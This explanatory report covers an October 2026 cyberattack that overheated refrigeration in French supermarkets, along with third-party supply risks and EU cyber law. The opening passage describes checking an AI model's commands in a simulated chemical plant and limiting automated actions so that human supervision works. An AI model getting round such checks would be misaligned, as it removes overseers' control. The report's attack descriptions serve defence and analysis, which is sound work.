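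These faults were changes to stored data, and the test ended before any door moved. *OperAItor* (2026) goes further and describes a language model operating a simulated chemical plant whose protective cut-outs stay active. It compares five ways of checking the model's commands, from testing whether the plant can execute them to predicting their consequences. Predicting consequences matters because a valid command can still bring a protective shutdown closer. Blocking every command would avoid that but also prevent the model from helping the plant recover.

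### Human supervision

Human approval helps against strange commands, such as a set point of 15 °C, but much less against reasonable responses to a false reading that the supervisor also sees. Supervisors need a separate source of information and enough time to use it. Cold store staff have hours to check the temperature with an inexpensive handheld thermometer, while the crew of the 737 MAX had only seconds. But CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to take over, and that false alarms distract them. Attackers can also forge the approval. Help Net Security reports that one in five survey respondents had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff, who often approve changes by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice.

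Limits on a system's actions make supervision more effective. Suppose an employee checks the cold store with a handheld thermometer every 12 hours, and an attacker begins sending false readings at a random moment. Without limits on the compressors, the store reaches 5 °C in 4 hours, so the employee has a one-in-three chance of finding the problem before then. If the compressors must run for at least 15 minutes every hour, the store takes 16 hours to reach 5 °C, so the next check comes in time even if the attack starts just after a check.

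## What risks come with other companies' devices and services, and what does the law require?

In the cold-store example, other companies make the thermometers, run the cloud service and maintain the compressors. Any of them can cause a wrong decision by making a mistake, ending a service or letting an attacker in. In October 2026, attackers exploited this dependence in France, where hundreds of supermarkets used refrigeration controllers that outside contractors could reach over the internet.

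### The attack on French supermarkets

Frost builds up on a freezer's cooling coil, so the controller regularly stops the cooling and warms the coil until the frost melts. Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) puts this defrosting at about two hours a day. According to the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, whose statement appears in Blick's *Des hackers iraniens soupçonnés d'avoir ciblé des supermarchés*, attackers took over controllers on the night of 11 to 12 October through the web interfaces that technicians use to change settings remotely. She said they started defrosting with no time limit and switched off the alarms that should sound when a probe gets too warm. She put the number of sites at about 700 and the number of fires at about 20.

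The chains' own figures from the first days total only about 500. Boursorama's *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* lists at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops, fewer than 100 from Coopérative U, about 30 from Monoprix and several from E.Leclerc. Carrefour reported another 80, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Some shops had probably not yet reported the attack, and the prosecutor's figure may include shops outside these chains.

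At an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the manager thought the attack had begun at about 11 pm. Nobody noticed until 4 am, when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. The cold room had reached 50 °C and set off the sprinklers, as ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports. If the room started at 3 °C, it warmed on average by

(50 − 3) ÷ 5 ≈ 9.4 °C an hour

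The cold store in the earlier example takes four hours to reach 5 °C with its compressors off. If it warmed by 9.4 °C an hour, it would take 13 minutes. Staff can't reliably respond that quickly at night, so the protection has to be in the equipment. For example, a timer in the heater's power supply could cut the power after 30 minutes and keep it off for the next five hours. That would still allow about two hours of defrosting a day, and nobody could change the timer through a web page. However, a coil with unusually heavy frost might need longer.

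Losses varied widely. The manager of a shop in Normandy threw away €3,000 of food and had the equipment running again the same day, according to The Business Times. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, Alsace, lost €270,000 of goods between them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. The head of Intermarché expected national losses of tens of millions of euros. If the total was €20 million, the average site lost about €29,000.

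The attackers probably used a program to change the settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* cites a *Le Monde* report that a technician at a supermarket near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second. Attackers there reportedly changed freezer settings from −22 °C to 150 °C. A controller that refused any freezer setting above −10 °C would have rejected that change. It would not have stopped the defrosting, because defrosting is a normal command and only its length was abnormal.

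### Changed settings and false readings

Reports of the attack describe changed settings and disabled alarms, not falsified readings, so the thermometers may well have measured the rising temperatures correctly. In Normandy, monitoring staff noticed irregular temperatures and alerted Beziaud early in the morning. In Gradignan, a correct reading of 50 °C would not have helped the manager if the alarm that depended on it was off.

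The attackers may also have been able to falsify the readings. In August 2026, the industrial security company Claroty demonstrated at the hacker conference DEF CON that a compromised Danfoss AK-SM 800A controller could disable cooling while reporting false temperatures. Food & Drink Business describes similar weaknesses in the XWEB Pro, made by the US company Copeland, and reports that both manufacturers have released fixes. Claroty needed less than 30 minutes to exploit the weaknesses with a common AI tool, according to Information Age's *Routers, home appliances at risk after fridge hacks, warns EU*.

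Claroty's work shows that an attacker could do this to those models, but not that anyone did it to a supermarket. False readings would have made the French attack harder to detect, because Beziaud's monitoring staff would have seen normal temperatures. Shops might also have sold food that had thawed and refrozen. In Lviv, investigators reported that the controllers did give false temperatures.

### Old software or weak passwords?

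Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, attributed the attack largely to their age, saying that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received software or security updates (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). It gave no figures. *EU cyber law won’t force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) reports that Copeland also referred to a vulnerability in a discontinued generation of controllers. But the attackers also got into some AK-SM 800A controllers, which Danfoss still supported. Their owners had not installed the updates, according to Tom’s Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés*.

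Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gave a Senate committee a different explanation. In testimony quoted in Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, he said the attackers had exploited basic security failures, such as weak passwords and controllers directly exposed to the internet, rather than the flaws researchers had documented in Danfoss equipment. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* notes that nobody has publicly established the precise method.

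If unpatched flaws were the main cause, replacing old controllers would remove much of the danger. If Strubel is right, an attacker could have entered a new, fully updated controller with a weak password just as easily, while an old one behind a well-configured firewall might have been safe. Strubel's account seems more reliable because his agency investigated the attack and does not sell controllers, whereas Danfoss has a commercial interest in replacing old equipment. Updates are still worth installing because the next attacker may use the published flaws.

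The companies involved also disagreed about who was responsible. Danfoss said it had long advised customers to replace old models. *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that retailers blamed their maintenance contractors. Intermarché's parent group told The Business Times that its refrigeration supplier was responsible for cleaning up the systems. By then the shops had already lost the food, and Intermarché expected the shops' insurance not to cover this kind of incident. ANSSI had advised against exposing industrial equipment to the internet since 2014, but Laurence points out in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that the agency has no power to impose such measures on supermarkets for their refrigeration.

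### The accusation against Iran and the second wave

On 9 November, the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation into the head and the two deputy heads of Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The prosecutor's office also requested international arrest warrants. Its evidence consists of methods typical of the unit, the use of Farsi, and internet addresses that lead to devices in Iran. Clubic also reports that US agencies link the unit to the compromise of at least 75 industrial controllers in the United States in late 2023, many of them in the water sector.

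The French foreign minister publicly blamed the Revolutionary Guards the same day, and Iran rejected the accusation. The published evidence supports a serious suspicion, but no court has tested that evidence, and attackers can disguise their internet addresses or imitate another group's methods. A week later, the EU's foreign policy chief announced that the EU was preparing new sanctions. All 27 member states would have to agree to them, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026).

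Similar attacks followed in at least nine European countries in early November. Supermarkets in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland found their freezers set to 50 °C, including about 40 Delhaize shops in Belgium and Luxembourg. Information Age reports further cases in the UK and at three regional blood banks in France. The French blood service lost no stock. The French accusation covers only the October attack in France, and Infobae reports that the authorities have not publicly blamed anyone for the November attacks.

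On 12 October, ANSSI's emergency response team, CERT-FR, published an alert, and the agency urged operators to disconnect exposed controllers or filter access to them. Attackers still reached an E.Leclerc shop in southern France the next night. CERT-FR also warned that resetting a controller to its factory settings would not be enough to secure it. An operator who did only that could have a working refrigerator while an intruder still had access to its controller.

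### When a manufacturer ends support

A year before the attack, Danfoss told customers in *Tech Insider October 2025* (2025) that it would stop all services for a long list of older products. These included the AK-SM 800, which it had declared end-of-life in May 2021, and the AK-SC 355, which it had phased out in 2016. After the attack, Danfoss named both of these models, among others.

The newsletter also described earlier attacks involving these products. In 2022, someone attacked sixteen Russian supermarkets that had AK-SM 800 controllers, and hackers got into forty shops in Israel. According to Danfoss, all the Israeli shops lacked a proper firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users. Danfoss also reported that only the AK-SM 800 was affected, although its sales team said the newer AK-SM 800A was installed there as well. This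 is some evidence that the newer model was safer, but the newsletter does not state how many newer controllers there were or whether attackers could reach them in the same way.

A refrigeration controller usually keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, so the owner may see no reason to replace it. The risk grows as researchers and attackers find new flaws that nobody will fix. Bill Moore, who heads the security company Xona Systems, told The Business Times that refrigeration and ventilation systems in shops are often 10 to 15 years old. If a controller lasts 15 years and the maker supports it for five years after the sale, it runs without updates for 10 years. If the five years instead run from the model's launch and the shop buys the controller in the fourth year, only one or two years of support remain.

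Danfoss gave new European cybersecurity legislation as a reason for its decision. It had continued to provide minor file updates for the AK-SM 800 after 2021, but wrote that the legislation no longer permitted this and that continuing to service old products would bring new legal obligations to maintain their security. Danfoss didn't identify the provision in its newsletter, and its explanation doesn't fit easily with the later interpretation by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that manufacturers don't have to fix vulnerabilities in products of this age. Uncertainty about the law may have led Danfoss to withdraw help that customers still used.

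### Why two brands may fail together

*Incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (Global Security Mag, 2026) reproduces ANSSI's statement, which names four product series: Danfoss AK-SM, Danfoss AK-SC, Copeland xweb and Dixell xweb. Copeland owns the Dixell brand, so the four series come from two manufacturers. A supermarket that tried to avoid depending on a single company by buying Copeland controllers for one cold room and Dixell controllers for another would have had an xweb product in both.

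Two thermometers sold under different brands may contain the same radio module, run the same software library or come from the same factory, even if the brands have different owners. Their vendors may also rent servers from the same cloud company. A fault in something they share can affect both thermometers, which is called a common-cause failure. Comparing the two thermometers does not reveal an error that the fault causes in both.

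In the French attack, the attackers got into both Danfoss and Dixell controllers in the same campaign, so equipment from two separate manufacturers did not fail independently. If weak passwords and internet exposure were the cause, the controllers shared a weakness in how people had installed and connected them. Buying from two manufacturers adds little protection if a shop gives one contractor the same password for both.

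Adding a second supplier also reduces the risk less than buyers may expect. Suppose a chain has 100 shops and each supplier has a 5% chance per year of a failure that stops all its controllers.

| | One supplier | Two independent suppliers, 50 shops each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some shops fail | 5% | 9.75% |
| Chance that all 100 shops fail | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average number of shops affected per year | 5 | 5 |

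The second supplier makes a failure of the whole chain twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of a smaller one. The average loss stays the same. This is a good trade for a food distributor that could survive losing half its shops for a day but not all of them. If both suppliers depend on the same cloud service and it fails, the chain still loses all 100 shops.

A wholesaler who adds a second alarm thermometer from a different manufacturer to a cold store can detect errors in the first one and still have an alarm if the first supplier's service stops. The second alarm needs its own way of reaching staff, because one failure can silence both alarms if they share a router or text-message service.

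### Cloud outages, remote shut-off and hidden connections

Suppose the rule that starts the cold store's compressors runs in the thermometer vendor's cloud. If the service stops while the compressors are off, the thermometers still work, but nobody receives their readings and no command reaches the store. After four hours the air reaches 5 °C. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may still be down for

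0.001 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours a year

Fifty interruptions of about ten minutes each would do no harm, but a single 8.8-hour interruption could spoil the food. The availability percentage in a contract does not distinguish between the two. If the same rule runs in a controller on the site, an outage interrupts only the remote display and the alarm messages.

A supplier that can change settings or install software remotely can also switch the equipment off. It might do so because of an unpaid bill, a government order or a mistake. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account gets the same power over every customer at once. The supplier needs much of the same access to repair faults, so having it is not evidence of bad intentions. Claroty's technical chief, Amir Preminger, told Infosecurity Magazine that connecting refrigeration controllers to the internet significantly reduces maintenance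 costs, because engineers can troubleshoot without travelling. The buyer still has to plan for someone misusing this access.

Some connections are hard for the buyer to see. If a compressor's controller contains a mobile-phone modem, messages sent through the modem bypass the wholesaler's router, and a firewall there cannot block them. The manual may not mention the modem, perhaps because the maker bought a ready-made circuit board that included it. Finding a modem shows that the device could communicate in an unexpected way. To establish that anyone has used it, let alone to cause harm, an investigator would need records of its messages or of commands that arrived through it.

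### What a buyer can do

The buyer first needs an inventory of the equipment and everyone who can control it. Preminger advises operators to list their devices, know who can access each one, and divide their networks into separate parts. For the cold store, the list should include the maker behind each brand, the software version, the date updates end, the cloud service, and every person or company with a login. Someone within the business should be responsible for the list, because a contractor's list may leave out equipment that another contractor installed.

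A buyer can find out much of this before signing a contract.

| Question for the supplier | Answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|
| On what date do security updates end? | A number of years with no starting date |
| What still works without the internet? | Only the screen |
| Who can change settings from outside? | Anyone with the installers' shared password |
| Who makes the controller and runs its cloud? | The companies behind the buyer's existing system |
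| Does the device have its own mobile connection? | The supplier does not know |
| Can the owner export the readings and calibration records? | Only while the subscription lasts |

The buyer can check the second answer by disconnecting the internet for a day while someone stands by with a handheld thermometer. A shorter test could miss a device that works from stored instructions for a few hours and then stops. Laura Duncan of the consultancy PwC told The Business Times that retailers are increasingly looking at whether they can operate offline after an attack.

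If the refrigeration has a separate network, an attacker who enters through an office computer or a card terminal cannot use that route to reach the compressors. The separation does not help if the controllers' web pages are still open to the internet. The safest arrangement sends readings out and accepts no commands from outside. If the contractor needs to change settings, the wholesaler can require a VPN and a personal account, and open the connection only during the repair. This makes urgent repairs slower, particularly at night.

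Supermarkets have a legal reason to connect their refrigerators, because European rules require timestamped temperature records and an alarm for abnormal warming, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But neither requirement seems to call for a controller that accepts settings from the internet. A recorder with its own probe could keep the records and send the alarms, and an attacker who took over the cooling controller would not automatically be able to silence those alarms.

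Separation is also the main option for an unsupported controller that is too expensive to replace immediately. According to Martin, guidance typically recommends putting such equipment on a separate network and limiting its internet access. CERT-FR advises checking a controller's temperature settings, defrost schedules, passwords and firmware before reconnecting it after an attack. The attacker may have changed any of these.

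### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products, entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. According to Kontron AIS's *Six Security Standards That Mechanical Engineering Companies Need to Know About*, the rules for bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties from 11 September 2026. The remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

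The reporting duties had therefore applied for one month when the French attack took place. Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect their products and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA told Martin that the duties cover products that customers still use but manufacturers no longer sell or support. The agency would not say whether any manufacturer had reported the French attack. If attackers got in only by guessing weak passwords, a manufacturer might argue that they had exploited no vulnerability in its product, though the attack could still count as a severe incident.

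Manufacturers that must report a vulnerability may not have to fix it. The act requires them to fix vulnerabilities and provide free security updates only during the support period, which the manufacturer defines. From December 2027, that period should reflect the product's expected lifetime. According to ENISA, the requirement does not apply if the manufacturer placed the product on the market before 11 December 2027 or if the product's support has ended. It does not cover any of the controllers in the French attack because they were all on the market before that date, and support for many of them had also ended. A new controller bought today would also be exempt, and if it lasts 15 years, it could still be in use in 2041.

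The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to new products from December 2026, but not to existing equipment. Under it, a product may count as defective if the manufacturer fails to provide security updates that are within its control. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep issuing updates, but they are liable only after someone has suffered damage.

Two other EU laws apply to some connected equipment. iVT International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* explains that the Radio Equipment Directive's requirements for internet-connected products have applied since 2025 and the Machinery Regulation covers products with safety functions. Most of these laws place duties on manufacturers, so they would not have required a supermarket to choose a strong password or a contractor to take a controller off the internet.

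None of the security duties described here clearly covers a false reading from a device that works as designed.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | Would it cover a correct thermometer next to a hairdryer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer | Probably not, because nobody has exploited a weakness in the product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security updates | Manufacturer, during the support period | Probably not, because no update would correct the reading |
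| Product Liability Directive, missing updates | Manufacturer | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Food rules on temperature records and alarms | Food business | The false reading would enter the record like any other |

Whether a sensor error involves a security weakness depends on its cause. If an attacker changes a thermometer's calibration constants through a software flaw, that flaw is a security weakness that the manufacturer may have to report and fix. iVT International describes a similar danger in farm machinery, where someone could alter unprotected calibration data so subtly that the only sign is a harvest 20% below expectation. It treats this as a product-liability risk for the manufacturer. If the thermometer is wrong because it has drifted with age, hangs in the wrong place or has ice on its probe, there may be no security weakness.

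Rules for particular kinds of device can go further. The US recall of Abbott's glucose sensors, for example, concerned falsely low readings caused by a production defect, not an attack. For an ordinary thermometer, the buyer can add the missing protection to the contract. It can specify how accurate the readings must be after several years, who checks them against a reference instrument and how often, and who pays for food lost because of wrong readings.
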